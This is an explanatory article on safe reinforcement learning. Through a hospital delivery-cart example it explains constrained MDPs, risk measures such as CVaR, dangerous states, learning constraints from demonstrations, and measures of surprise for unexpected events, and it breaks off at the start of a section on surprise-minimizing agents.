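# Safe reinforcement learning: avoiding danger and responding correctly to unexpected events

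## Agents that learn from reward, and what safety asks of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers call the program an agent and everything it acts upon its environment. Unlike an image classifier, which learns from examples that people have labelled, the agent has no correct answers to copy. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) uses chess to show where learning from a score is useful, because winning is easy to define but few people can say which moves will achieve it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists uses beyond games, including traffic signals, energy management, satellite docking and self-driving cars. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train and use such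 agents where a mistake can hurt someone or destroy something.

### The learning loop

For example, a delivery cart in a hospital might carry medicines from the pharmacy down a long corridor to a ward. The ward's door is at the end of the corridor, beside an open stairwell. The cart earns reward for speed, but its wheels can slip, and if it goes over the top step, it falls and breaks.

The agent learns in short time steps. At each step it observes the state, here the cart's speed and its distance from the stairs, and picks an action: speed up, hold speed or brake. The cart moves, which produces the next state, and the agent receives a reward for that step. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, so the agent may choose different actions in the same state.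 Training adjusts the network's weights.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. This is a strong assumption, and it fails if, for example, the cart's grip depends on whether a cleaner mopped the floor ten minutes ago but the designer's states leave this out because no sensor detects it.

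The agent's goal is to earn as much as possible over the long run and not merely at the next step. With the letters changed slightly, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, and r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t at step t. The sum inside the brackets is the discounted return of a single run. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all the runs the policy might produce.

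The discount factor γ keeps the endless sum of rewards finite and makes an early delivery worth more than a late one, but it also reduces the weight of distant harm. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 percent of its full value, and one fifty steps ahead for about half a percent. If a reckless move causes a fall fifty steps later, a 1,000-point penalty for the fall counts for only about 5 points when the agent chooses that move.

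Some algorithms estimate the value of each action, which is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network directly to make actions that led to high returns more probable. Actor-critic methods combine the two. None of these methods needs a description of how the cart moves, which is much of their appeal and also the root of the safety problem. Schoellig and colleagues compare families of learning methods by the guarantees they provide, and their table lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model.

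### Exploration

To find a better action than its best so far, an agent has to explore, which means trying actions that look worse on present evidence. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks a random action with some small probability and follows its current policy the rest of the time. Schoellig and colleagues show the effect on a textbook task, in which an agent learns to swing a pole upright and balance it. The agent's scores fluctuate during training and sometimes get worse, partly because of the random actions.

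This does no harm when the pole is simulated. But suppose the hospital cart is at the ward door, where one of its three actions, speeding up, would take it over the edge, and it chooses at random one time in twenty. Exploration alone then has a 1 in 60 chance of destroying the cart at each such step. If every trip includes one such step, the hospital loses a cart every 60 trips on average, even if the policy is already perfect apart from these random choices.

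More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. Some methods assume that an untried action is good until experience shows otherwise, which makes the stairwell attractive because the cart has never gone down it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that following one exploratory plan over many steps may do more harm than scattered random moves, since consistently pursuing a bad plan can take the agent into greater danger. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) says that most exploration methods "are blind to the risk of actions".

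### Training, simulation and deployment

The obvious remedy is to let the agent make its mistakes where they do no harm. In robotics, engineers commonly train a policy in a simulator and then move it to the physical machine, where errors have real consequences. Some systems keep learning after deployment, and others learn on the hardware from the start. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour without trying any actions itself. This avoids dangerous experiments, but the finished policy may encounter situations that the record hardly covers.

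Simulation has the same weakness, because a simulated corridor contains only the friction, obstacles and people that somebody thought to include. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation. Engineers try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality with methods such as domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings from run to run so that the policy cannot depend on any one setting.

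*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts an engineering method for finding hazards, shows how narrow a clearance to deploy can be. After initial training and testing, it rates its agent as safe to deploy only in conditions that closely match the training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. The rating applies to the agent in those conditions, so it does not cover stronger wind. To widen the bounds, the developers added training stages at each wind level, with 3 million time steps per stage.

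### Why a high average is not enough

A safe reinforcement learning agent must stay out of danger and act correctly when something happens that its training did not include. Later sections define both requirements more exactly. The cart example shows that a high expected return guarantees neither.

Suppose a slow trip earns 6 points and never ends in a fall, while a fast trip earns 10 points if the cart stays upright and scores −1,000 if it slips and falls. Suppose also that on the floor used in training, the cart falls on one in 1,000 fast trips. The average for fast trips is then 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or 8.99 points. This is almost 50% more than for slow trips, so an agent that maximizes the average will correctly choose to go fast. At 40 trips a day, a cart will fall down the stairs about once every 25 days.

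García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Heger in which two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, plus an identical discounted term for each. In the worst case, the first policy earns 44 and the second still earns 310. Under the standard objective of maximizing expected return, the agent chooses the first policy, which earns one point more on average but 266 points less in the worst case.

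With these numbers, the designer has set the penalty too low. Once the penalty for a fall exceeds 3,990 points, the slow trip has the higher average and the cart slows down. Where designers know the odds and can put a number on the harm, a penalty may be all they need. But the agent has to learn the odds from experience. Over 500 fast training trips there is a 61 percent chance that the cart never falls, and then the size of the penalty makes no difference because the agent never receives it. If the training takes place in the real corridor, the agent can learn about the penalty only by breaking carts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar reasons for rejecting the idea that safety is just one more reward term. A violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even during training, and a smooth numerical penalty may be unable to represent it.

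Suppose the cleaners wax the floor, which never happened in training, and a fast cart now falls once in 50 trips. With the original penalty of 1,000 points, the average for fast trips drops from 8.99 to −10.2, so going slowly is now much better. The trained policy still goes fast. The 8.99 average was accurate for the old floor but gives no information about any other. A heavier penalty would have helped here by luck, because it would have made the cart go slowly everywhere. It would not have taught the cart what to do about a jammed wheel or a patient lying across the corridor.

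An agent can succeed at one of the two tasks and fail at the other. A cart that keeps a perfect distance from the stairs on every floor it has trained on could still slide over them on a waxed floor. Another cart could detect the wax and stop, but follow a policy that allows one fall per 1,000 trips on dry floors.

Researchers define safe reinforcement learning differently. García and Fernández define it as learning policies with a high expected return when it is also important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, during learning as well as deployment. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance across conditions, obedience to constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and a way for people to intervene. They treat robust reinforcement learning, which aims to cope with uncertainty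 about the environment and the agent's own information, as a separate idea but include it in their definition of safety. The last two meanings also matter for the cart. If its designers were wrong to reward speed in a hospital corridor, careful driving will not correct the objective.

### Where the requirement came from

Control engineers were working on this problem long before anyone trained a neural network to drive. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes two of their older traditions. In robust control, the engineer states in advance how large the disturbances can be and designs one fixed controller that stays stable under all of them. In adaptive control, the controller adjusts itself during operation, but only to unknowns whose form the engineer has already specified, such as the weight of a cart's load. Both can come with formal guarantees, but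 these hold only for the kinds of trouble the engineer specified in advance. Robust designs also usually perform poorly because they always prepare for the worst case. Reinforcement learning generally does without a prior model, so it adapts to tasks that nobody can describe in equations, but it gives up the formal guarantees.

From the 1990s, researchers developed separate methods for recovering some of that safety. The 2015 survey by García and Fernández grouped them under the name "safe reinforcement learning" and sorted them into two families. One changes what the agent maximizes, for example by scoring a policy on its worst outcome or by adding a constraint. The other keeps the same objective but changes how the agent explores, using a teacher, prior knowledge or a measure of risk.

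A year later, Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley included both concerns in a list of five practical problems in preventing accidents, which they illustrated with an office-cleaning robot. Safe exploration means that the robot may experiment with ways of mopping but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means that it must recognize when its surroundings differ from those of its training, since habits learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. The paper attributes both problems to what the agent has or has not learned, even though its designers have the right objective. It also sets two requirements for a changed environment that still hold up well. The system should often perform well, and it should be able to tell when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

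They also called safe exploration arguably the most studied problem on their list, and the field has grown a great deal since. In 2021, Brunke and colleagues reported that the literature on safe reinforcement learning had gone from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed AI safety papers found by November 2023. Safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters when they mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts. They labelled 54 papers (about 14 percent) as dealing with unsafe exploration and 47 (about 12 percent) as dealing with conditions that change over time. A paper could have more than one label, so these two groups together make up between 14 and 26 percent of the research reviewed, including some work on systems that do not use reinforcement learning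 in the group on changing conditions. The largest group, with 110 papers, dealt with noisy data and outliers.

The focus of safety research has since shifted, though not by much for this field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines a larger collection of 1,780 safety papers, which runs to July 2025 and includes work from company laboratories. It found that badly specified systems had become the most discussed risk, while unsafe exploration and shifting conditions were still common subjects.

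The earlier review also recorded how researchers tested their ideas. Of the 383 papers, 86 mainly used simulated agents, and only seven were about testing in the real world.

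## What counts as danger

Researchers must define danger in a form a program can use before they can train an agent to avoid it. Most do this by giving the agent a cost at each time step, separate from its reward. The cost is zero when nothing is wrong and positive when the agent does harm or breaks a safety rule. The designer then sets a limit on the cost, called a constraint.

### A limit on the average

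An MDP with costs and limits added is a constrained MDP. In its most common form, the task is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

The left side is the usual objective. On the right, c is the cost of a step and d is the budget. A policy whose expected cost exceeds d does not qualify, however much reward it earns. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven kinds of constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They attribute this one's popularity to the cost sum having the same form as the reward sum, which lets existing theory and algorithms carry over.

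Because the limit applies to an average, it can fail to distinguish frequent minor accidents from rare serious ones. Suppose the hospital cart incurs a cost of 1 for scraping a wall and 100 for falling down the stairs. Policy A scrapes a wall once on every trip, while Policy B never touches a wall but falls down the stairs on one trip in 100. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 1 per trip, so both meet a limit of 1 and both exceed a limit of 0.5.

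Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how bad the worst episodes get. They trained agents with five standard algorithms on up to three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and ran each finished policy 100 times with a cost budget of 25 per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies were also over budget on average, so checking the average cost would have caught them. Only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task was within budget on average but over it in the worst episodes. Its average cost was 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. It also earned a return of only 2.9, while three other algorithms earned about 25 on the same task.

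Language models trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts by requiring every response to be harmless, but relaxes this to a limit on average harm because the stricter requirement is so hard to guarantee. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two responses that score −10 and 5 for harm, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second response is harmful. In one experiment, they began with a model that already met the average limit although nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training against that limit did not make it safer. Negative scores make the problem worse because a very harmless response offsets a harmful one. The cart's scores never fall below zero, so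 its uneventful trips can lower the average but can't cancel out a fall.

### Stricter limits

Let C be the total cost of one trip. One alternative is to limit the probability of a bad trip:

$$\Pr(C > b)\le \delta$$

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trains agents under a limit of this kind, known in finance as value at risk. With b at 10 and δ at 0.1 percent, policy A passes and policy B fails. A related version limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, so the result depends on which states the designer labels unsafe. If only the foot of the stairs counts, the probability is zero for A and 1 percent for B. If touching a wall also counts, the probability for A is 100 percent. A 5 percent limit then rejects A, whose cart only scrapes paint, and accepts B, whose cart sometimes falls downstairs.

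Value at risk also ignores how bad the bad trips are, as *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) points out. If a fall injured someone and cost 10,000 instead of 100, policy B's probability of a bad trip would still be 1 percent. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, fixes this by averaging the cost over the worst fraction α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

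Here F_C⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. For the worst tenth of trips, policy A's CVaR is 1. In 1,000 trips policy B falls about ten times, so its worst 100 trips are ten falls and 90 uneventful trips, and its CVaR is 10. A CVaR limit of 5 therefore allows policy A and rules out policy B. It also guarantees that no more than a tenth of trips cost over 5, since otherwise the worst tenth would average more than 5.

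A designer can instead limit the cost of each step. This does not help if the limit still applies to an average. If A always scrapes the wall at the same step and B always falls at the same step, the expected cost at that step is 1 for both. What separates them is requiring the limit to hold with probability 1, either for each step or for the whole trip:

$$\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\big)=1 \;\text{ for every } t, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Pr(C\le d)=1$$

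Wachi and colleagues show that the whole-trip version can be restated as a step limit, where each step may use no more than what remains of the budget. If the budget is 25 and the cart has used 20, the next step's cost can be at most 5. This form is easier to work with because the agent no longer has to predict the cost of an entire trip.

The strictest version allows no cost at all. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for this version in *SB-TRPO* when any cost means a catastrophe, but would keep positive budgets for things like battery use. If costs cannot be negative, their average is zero only if practically every trip has zero cost, so requiring a zero average is as strict as requiring zero cost with probability 1.

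The table gives the lowest limit that each policy can meet.

| What the designer limits | Policy A: a scrape every trip | Policy B: a fall once in 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a trip | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost at each step | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that a trip costs more than 10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of trips | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of any step, with probability 1 | 1 | 100 |
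| Cost of any trip, with probability 1 | 1 | 100 |
| No cost at all | fails | fails |

Stricter limits usually mean less reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, and setting a limit does not ensure that the agent meets it. Wagner and colleagues trained agents with eleven methods and a target of zero cost. On each of the four harder tasks, the safest method completed between 84 and 93 percent of episodes without a violation, but its average reward was negative. Rare harm is also hard to measure. Policy B has a 37 percent chance of never falling in 100 test trips, in which case its measured CVaR would be zero.

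The plain average is a reasonable measure for harms that recur and add up. If a fall is exactly 100 times as bad as a scrape, policies A and B do equal harm in the long run, and a hospital with 50 carts and one repair budget has no reason to prefer either. Anyone who finds policy B worse should give a fall a higher cost. At 10,000, policy B's average rises to 100, above an ordinary limit. The average does not work where a single loss ends the whole project. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of Mars rovers, which NASA's engineers want to be safe with high probability and not merely on average.

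### Unsafe states and dangerous states

A state is unsafe if the agent has already broken the safety rule, for example if a cart is lying at the foot of the stairs. In a dangerous state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but every available action carries too much risk. A cart sliding towards the stairs still has a cost of zero, but it may already be too late to stop it.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb, which will hit it however hard the driver brakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not a violation itself but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Where the outcome depends on chance, it makes more sense to ask how much risk remains if the agent does its best from now on. A state s that is not yet unsafe is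 dangerous if

$$\min_{\pi}\;\Pr_{\pi}\big(\text{the agent ever reaches an unsafe state}\mid s\big)>\delta$$

where δ is the highest acceptable risk. In an irrecoverable state this probability is 1.

People decide which states are unsafe, but whether a state is dangerous also depends on physics. Suppose the cart is 3 metres from the top step and moving at 2 metres per second. On a dry floor, its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops within 1 metre. On a waxed floor, they slow it by only 0.5 metres per second every second, so it would need 4 metres to stop and goes over the edge after 2 seconds. The unsafe states are the same on both floors, but more states are dangerous on the waxed one. If the cart has no sensor for grip, it cannot detect which floor it is on.

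*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, so an agent that can predict that far ahead can avoid irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones. With steps of a tenth of a second, the cart on the waxed floor has to predict 20 steps ahead. If it predicts only ten, it detects no violation. It also needs a model of how it moves to make these predictions.

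A limit on each step's cost does not remove the problem, because the agent can reach a state where no action satisfies it. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a limit of 0.1 where every available action costs 0.5. Their solution assumes an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state whenever it cannot find a safe enough action. This is realistic for a robot with a person standing by, though they acknowledge that such help can be expensive in hazardous places. An emergency stop would not help a cart whose brakes cannot hold it on the wax unless it came before the cart started to slide.

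*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that authors do not agree on what to call these states. It calls a state "safe" but "unviable" when a robot has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* would count the same state as unsafe, and *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* would count it as neither safe nor unsafe. A claim that an agent visits only safe states therefore means little without a definition of "safe". Gu and colleagues also list a definition based on reversibility, under which an agent is safe if it can always return to any state it has visited. A cart that scrapes the wall on every trip could meet this definition, although the cart at the foot of the stairs does not.

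### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Instead of setting a limit on the cost, a designer could subtract the cost from the reward, so that the agent maximizes r − λc for some fixed weight λ. But sometimes no value of λ has the same effect as the limit.

Suppose a slow trip earns 6 points and never scrapes the wall, while a fast trip earns 10 points and always scrapes it once. The hospital will accept an average of one scrape every two trips. The best policy is to go fast on half the trips, for an average of 8 points. If each scrape instead carries a fixed penalty, the agent always goes fast when the penalty is below 4 points and always goes slowly when it is above 4. At 4, every mixture of fast and slow trips averages 6 points, including going fast every time, so the agent has no reason to settle on half.

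*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a patrol task, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third region between them. No fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that the agent learns to do this. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that the problem also arises in deep learning outside reinforcement learning. In its simplest example, every penalty weight gives a solution that either breaks the limit or stays much further within it than necessary.

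They add two practical objections. First, developers cannot tell from the penalty weight λ how much of the penalized quantity to expect, so they have to find a suitable weight by trial and error. In one example, it took seven full training runs to meet the requirement that at least half of a network's parameters be zero. Second, a penalty weight makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering λ looks like routine tuning, but raising the limit from one scrape to two is a visible change that the hospital can question. For safety, this may be the best argument for constraints, and it holds even when a suitable weight exists. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit negotiable preferences, and that an agent may meet a limit in training and exceed it on new data. Many training methods enforce a limit by adjusting a penalty weight during training.

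### Dangers that nobody listed

All these definitions depend on a cost function or a list of unsafe states, and people can list only the dangers they think of. If the designers assigned costs to scrapes and falls but forgot about oxygen hoses, a cart can run over a hose on every trip and still record zero cost, so a stricter cost limit would not help.

One response is to learn the constraints from people who do the job safely. A porter may steer the cart around hoses without ever having thought of it as a rule. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the program compares the porter's routes with those that would earn the most reward. If the porter regularly passes up a faster route, there may be an unstated rule against it. But several sets of rules can explain the same behaviour. A porter who keeps to the left may be avoiding the stairs, leaving room for beds or following a habit.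 Researchers usually look for the smallest set of constraints that fits, which is convenient but may not be correct.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) try to avoid this ambiguity by not inferring rules. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a second network to detect whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations. If the state does not, a penalty replaces some or all of the agent's reward, and the method keeps the estimated value of acting there low.

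The SafeQIL experiments used 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with zero cost. SafeQIL's average costs on the four tasks were 34, 29, 70 and 57, compared with 49, 392, 299 and 245 for an agent trained only on reward. This is a large improvement on three tasks, but still far from the humans' zero. On two tasks SafeQIL's average return was below zero, while the humans earned 14.1 and 7.5. Two earlier methods that infer constraints each had a cost of about 63 on the first task in their best configurations, which is worse than the reward-only agent. One of them did much better, with a cost of 5.5, on a task where the agent only had to stay inside a boundary.

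Demonstrations can therefore reveal some dangers that the designers forgot, but only those that the demonstrators met and avoided. If the porters never worked on a waxed floor, their routes don't show how to drive on one. A method that treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe would make the robot cautious there, but just as cautious on a harmless new carpet.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

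The mathematics also doesn't specify what d, δ and α should be. One fall per 1,000 trips is a valid limit, and so is one per million, which at 40 trips a day allows a fall every 68 years. Safety-Gymnasium's usual budget of 25 is a convention for comparing algorithms. Wagner and colleagues object that such positive budgets confuse the safety requirement with a setting that researchers tune. When they raised the limit from 0 to 15 for existing methods, agents on the easier tasks became much less safe but earned little extra reward.

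Bragg and Habli's *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018) approaches the question through the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that engineers use to justify putting a system into service. The top claim, that the system is "acceptably safe", has no definite meaning until someone specifies the system, its environment and what is acceptable to the people it affects. Those people may disagree about how to weigh safety against privacy or liberty, and the risks and benefits may fall on different groups. For example, the hospital saves money when its carts go faster, but the patients in the corridor bear much of the risk, and an average over trips does not show this difference.

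Bragg and Habli also warn that the strictest limit is not always the safest. An overprotective cost function can remove the benefit of using a learning agent, and too many constraints may reduce overall safety, for instance by ruling out the safest action. A cart that crawls along the corridor will never fall down the stairs, but it may deliver an urgent medicine too late. If the cost function covers only what happens to the cart, the delay does not count as harm. Bragg and Habli ask developers to state these trade-offs explicitly in the safety case, where the people affected can challenge them, but they offer no formula for the right limit.

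## What makes an event unexpected

A cost function covers the dangers that designers thought of or demonstrators encountered, but the agent also has to act when other events happen. An event is unexpected if the agent's training or model gave it little or no probability. An event can be unexpected for several reasons, and more training helps with only some of them.

### Four kinds of unexpected event

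The mildest kind of unexpected event is a rare one that the agent's model includes. If the cart's wheels slip on one dry-floor trip in 1,000, and the model contains that figure, the agent can plan for a slip even though it is unusual. More data from the same corridor will improve the estimate.

A wet floor is different because it changes the dynamics. The cart brakes at the same speed and the same distance from the stairs, but the probabilities for the next state are no longer those it learned. *NovelGym* (2024), a simulator for testing agents in changing worlds, defines a change of dynamics as a difference between the old and new transition functions for at least one state and action. More training on dry floors would only make the agent more confident in the wrong probabilities.

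Suppose a child grabs the cart and pulls. The cart's state contains its speed and its distance from the stairs, but nothing that could represent a child, so the agent cannot assign this event even a low probability. It can only detect that the cart is slowing down for no apparent reason, and it may respond by driving harder against the pull. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) uses the term "class novelty" for objects of a kind the agent has never seen, such as a new type of building in Monopoly besides houses and hotels. A new colour on the board need not cause an agent any difficulty.

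The fourth kind involves an opponent. A thief who wants the medicines might discover that the cart swerves towards the stairs whenever something rolls at it from the wall side. This might happen by chance once in a million trips, but a thief who knows about it can make it happen on every trip, so past frequencies no longer indicate the risk. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) represents unfamiliar behaviour by others as a set of actions separate from those the agent knows. The agent must learn through interaction what these actions require and what they do. But an opponent can also succeed by using familiar actions at the worst moment.

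Ordinary events can do the same without an opponent. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which studies language-model agents that operate a computer through its command line, points out that some failures depend on ordinary events occurring in a particular combination and order. For example, the cart may have trained with heavy loads and with worn brakes, but never with both at once.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) uses a finer classification, with a hierarchy of seven levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules and goals. The child would count as a new agent, and the thief brings a new goal. The list may not cover every possible novelty, according to the paper.

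### Unexpected to whom

The same event can surprise the agent, its designers or an onlooker, in any combination. If the designers know about the corridor's fire doors but left them out of the simulator, a closing door surprises only the agent. If they varied the floor's friction widely in simulation but never thought about wax, a waxed floor may surprise them even though the agent handles it. A visitor who sees the cart brake at an empty doorway may think the cart is faulty, although the agent has learned that people come out of that door. An onlooker's surprise is a reason to ask for an explanation, which a later section covers.

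Whether an event is unexpected also depends on the agent's sensors and internal model. *NovelGym* gives the example of flipping a building's layout. This change is new to an agent that assumes a fixed layout, but perhaps not to one that measures distances with a laser.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines a state of the world as new if its dissimilarity to every state experienced so far exceeds a threshold. It applies the same test separately to the sensor data, and also considers whether the agent classifies the input as new. The three results can differ. A waxed floor that looks like a dry one is an "imperceptible" novelty, since the world has changed but the observation has not. A camera glitch in a familiar corridor is a "faux" novelty, since only the observation is new. In general, establishing that a state is truly new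 requires a full record of the world, which the agent never has.

### Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise

Surprise measures how far an observation departs from what the agent, or a person watching it, predicted. The simplest measure, Shannon surprise, depends only on the probability p that the observer gave to the event:

$$S=-\log_2 p$$

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and an event that the model considers impossible has infinite surprise. The model has no value of p for the child, so the agent can only compute the surprise of the odd speed readings that the child causes.

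Shannon surprise is high for any improbable event, even if the observer learns nothing from it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Mutual Information Surprise* with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. If the board has 1,024 equal squares, every throw has a surprise of 10 bits, but an observer learns nothing about the board. One correction subtracts the surprise of the most likely outcome, which gives zero for every throw. However, this requires knowing that outcome's true probability, which an agent in a real corridor does not know.

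Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer begins with a probability for each hypothesis h about the world and updates these probabilities after seeing the data D. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the old beliefs to the new:

$$S_{\text{Bayes}}=\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid D)}{P(h)}$$

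Itti and Baldi proposed this measure. According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, they named its unit the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis.

For example, suppose the wheels slip on one trip in 1,000 when the floor is dry and on one in 50 when it is wet, and the agent believes there is a 1 percent chance that the floor is wet. The overall probability of a slip is then 0.00119, so a slip has a Shannon surprise of 9.7 bits. A slip raises the agent's probability that the floor is wet from 1 percent to about 17 percent, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.48 bits. An agent that was certain the floor was dry would have a slightly higher Shannon surprise, 10 bits, but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because no slip could change its belief.

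Long experience, much like certainty, makes an agent's beliefs hard to change. Wang and colleagues call such an agent "stubborn" because each new observation counts for less as data accumulates. In their example from physics, the J particle has an unusually long lifetime for its class, but a single sighting would hardly have changed a belief built on many earlier particles, so Bayesian surprise could miss one of the field's important discoveries. Proposed corrections compare the experienced observer with a beginner who has no strong beliefs, but choosing the beginner's beliefs is difficult and subjective.

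### Mutual information surprise

Wang and colleagues have a broader objection to both measures. Each normally scores a single observation, and each has only one direction, from unsurprising to surprising. Neither shows whether the system is still learning. Their alternative uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing an input x reduces uncertainty about an output y. For the cart, x could be its speed and the braking force, and y the distance in which it stops. If Î_n is the estimate from the first n observations, the mutual information surprise after m more is

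$$\text{MIS}=\hat I_{n+m}-\hat I_n$$

They derive a range that should contain this difference, with a chosen probability, as long as the strength of the relationship between input and output has not changed. A value below the range suggests that the system is collecting redundant data or that the relationship has become noisier. A value above it suggests less noise, a discovery, or exploration so rapid that the system never checks what it has found.

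They tested the measure on a simple function, the last digit of a number, beginning with 100 examples. When the system sampled new numbers normally, MIS stayed within its range, while the Shannon and Bayesian scores for single observations spiked erratically. When the system observed the same number 100 times, or received random digits instead of correct ones, MIS fell below the range. All six tests matched the predictions, but each reproduced a situation the theory already described, so a simulation of mobile pollution sensors is more informative. Using MIS to decide where to sample and which data to forget reduced the average error of four sampling strategies by 24 to 76 percent. Discarding old data whenever the accumulated Shannon surprise passed a threshold made all four worse.

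MIS has two weaknesses for a cart near a stairwell. It requires at least two new observations, because one reading isn't enough to tell whether that reading was informative or a mistake. It also assumes that observations are independent, but each of the cart's readings depends on the last one and on what the cart did. MIS is better suited to monitoring whether an agent's knowledge is still growing than to stopping the agent in time.

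### Surprise is not danger

None of these measures indicates whether an event is harmful. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Itti and Baldi's "snow-screen paradox", in which a television shows random static. If the screen has 10,000 pixels, each black or white with equal probability, every frame has a Shannon surprise of 10,000 bits. Bayesian surprise fades because the viewer concludes that the screen is showing static, not because static is harmless.

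Conversely, a deadly state can look familiar. Suppose a fault delays the cart's distance readings by ten steps of 0.1 seconds each. If the cart is moving towards the stairs at 2 metres per second, it is already at the top step when the reading is 2 metres, but the agent has seen that reading on every trip. Dangerous behaviour can also become familiar. An agent that drove fast past the stairs throughout training and happened never to fall will not find it unexpected.

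Boult and colleagues separate harmful from harmless novelty by calculating regret, which is the agent's loss minus the loss of the best possible action in the same situation. They used a simulated cart that the agent pushes left or right to keep a pole upright. Changing gravity within reasonable limits made the agent's predictions wrong but did not affect its performance, because the correct push was usually the same. A sideways force on the cart reduced performance because it changed the correct push. Regret measures what matters for safety here, but an agent can't use it as an alarm, because calculating it requires knowing the best action and usually the outcome.

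### Agents that avoid surprise

If surprises are often bad, an agent that avoids them might stay safe without a list of dangers. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested a version of this idea. Their agent has no task reward. During each episode, it fits a probability distribution p_θ to the states it has visited, and its reward for reaching a state is

$$r(s_t)=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

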